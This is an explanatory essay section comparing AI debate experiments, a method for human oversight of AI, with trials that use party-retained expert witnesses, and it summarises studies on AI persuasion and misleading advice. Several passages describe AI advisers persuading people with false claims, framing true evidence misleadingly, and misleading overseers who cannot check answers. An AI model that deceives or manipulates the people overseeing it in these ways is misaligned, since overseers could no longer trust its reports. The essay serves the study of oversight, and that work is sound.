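In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people hold text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. Its advantage seemed to come from the volume of its claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

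The listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was unreliable. Their suspicion that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

That study's results suggest that a judge will depend heavily on the opposing adviser to expose false claims. They don't show that a wrong adviser would beat a right one in a debate, because each listener heard only one persuader and political opinions have no agreed right answers. Equal word limits may not give the opposing adviser enough room to refute every false claim. If a false claim takes 10 words to make and 30 to refute, an adviser with 100 words can make ten, and an opponent with the same limit can refute only three.

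Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared how persuasive arguments sound with how well reasoned they are. They collected 192 debates between people and AI systems on a British political topic. In 9,702 comparisons, members of the public ranked the AI systems as the most persuasive. A program that applied formal rules of argument rated the same systems much lower, while the human debaters remained competitive. A judge who relies on how persuasive an adviser sounds may therefore choose the one with the weaker case.

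A judge might instead use advisers' past records to decide which one to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with a single AI adviser and questions about science and reasoning. In one experiment, the adviser was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's correct answer, with an average confidence of 95%.

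Among participants who learned the correct answer after each question, 67% gave up their own correct answer when an adviser that had been right four times made a false argument against it, compared with 21% when the adviser had been wrong four times. Among participants who did not learn the correct answers, 38% gave way to the previously accurate adviser and 48% to the inaccurate one, which was not a significant difference. Jurors, and people overseeing AI on questions they can't check, will usually not learn the correct answers either. In an earlier experiment, even participants who noticed that the adviser was often wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading them.

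Jones and colleagues found little evidence overall that the adviser was more persuasive when it was right. Khan's advisers were more persuasive when they were right, but they faced an opponent and had to support their arguments with quotations that the judge could trust.

Another possible advantage is sincerity, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports. The added persuasiveness helps the judge if the model's belief is true. But if both advisers are copies of a model with a false belief, the copy defending that belief will argue better.

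A judge may reach a correct verdict from accurate statements and still be left with a misleading impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that an adviser can still choose how to frame true evidence and what else to mention. The two toxicologists in the solvent case did this when they described the same disease rates differently.

### The courtroom and the experiments compared

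The table compares an ordinary American trial, in which each side hires its own experts, with the AI debates.

| Condition | Trial with party-retained experts | AI debate experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the adviser | Each side's lawyer, who can keep looking until an expert helps | The researchers, who usually have the same model argue both sides |
| Whether it knows its side | Yes, unless a party uses a blinded expert | Yes, except that the critic tested by Elasky and colleagues had no assigned side |
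| Whether the judge can check claims | Through cross-examination and the opposing expert, though jurors may not see the underlying data | Software confirmed quotations from the stories, advisers cited sources on COVID-19, and AI judges could work through programs and puzzles |
| Penalty for a false claim | Perjury charges or a damaged reputation, though courts can seldom prove that an opinion is dishonest | Usually only the risk of losing the judge's vote |
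| Cost of more questions | A median of $500 an hour for the expert's testimony, as well as the lawyers' time | Very little, apart from the judge's time |
| Skill of the judge | Jurors who may hear days of evidence and then discuss it, or an experienced judge sitting alone | Usually one person with a few minutes to decide, or a weaker AI model |

AI advisers have the clearest advantage in how people select them. Michael and colleagues discuss adversarial litigation as both a model and a warning. They report its traditional defence and its critics' complaints that the more skilful or better-funded side has an unfair advantage, that lawyers ambush each other with evidence they have kept secret, and that trials take too long. The researchers think that using identical models on both sides could remove differences in skill and access to information, and that AI can carry on long debates far more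 easily than people in a courtroom.

Using one model for both advisers also prevents expert shopping, provided that the overseer sets up both sides. Khan's software drafted 16 arguments and kept the most persuasive, which resembles expert shopping, but it did this equally for both advisers. If a company could choose the model that defends its own product, it would have the same advantage as a lawyer who shops for an expert.

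However, two copies of a model probably share even more mistakes than two human experts from the same field, and neither copy can point out an error that it cannot recognise. The experiments with assigned answers do not reveal this problem, because the researchers made sure that one adviser defended the right answer. An overseer with a new question has no such guarantee, and both advisers may argue well for wrong answers.

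AI advisers' claims are easier to check than expert witnesses' when the evidence is a text or a program. Software can confirm a quotation instantly, while a court must wait for a lawyer to raise it in cross-examination. But most disputes between expert witnesses are about what the evidence means. Judge Shoob could not have used an automatic check to determine whether the studies of spermicides were good enough to rule out a link with birth defects.

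Judges in these experiments can question advisers easily, but this has helped them less than one might expect. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who could question the advisers were no more accurate than people who only read the debate, and Elasky's AI judges gained nothing from later rounds. However, a quarter of the mistakes in Michael's human debates came after the judge had stopped at the first round, before either adviser could answer the other, so a first reply may help even if many more do not. Researchers can also repeat a debate with the speakers in a different order, which a court can't easily do with a trial. Carro and colleagues did this to keep the order from favouring one side.

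The weak penalties put AI advisers at a disadvantage, since even small fines worked well on Boudreau and McCubbins's student experts. But courts have only a small advantage over AI advisers here, because their own penalties are so hard to enforce.

The judges in the AI experiments usually had less time and help than a jury does, so the results may underestimate what a careful overseer could learn. But the overseer may face much harder questions and more capable advisers than any in the experiments. Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim: "The case is won or lost in jury selection." Their results fit the maxim fairly well, since debates between copies of the same model helped people and GPT-5.2 but misled Gemma.
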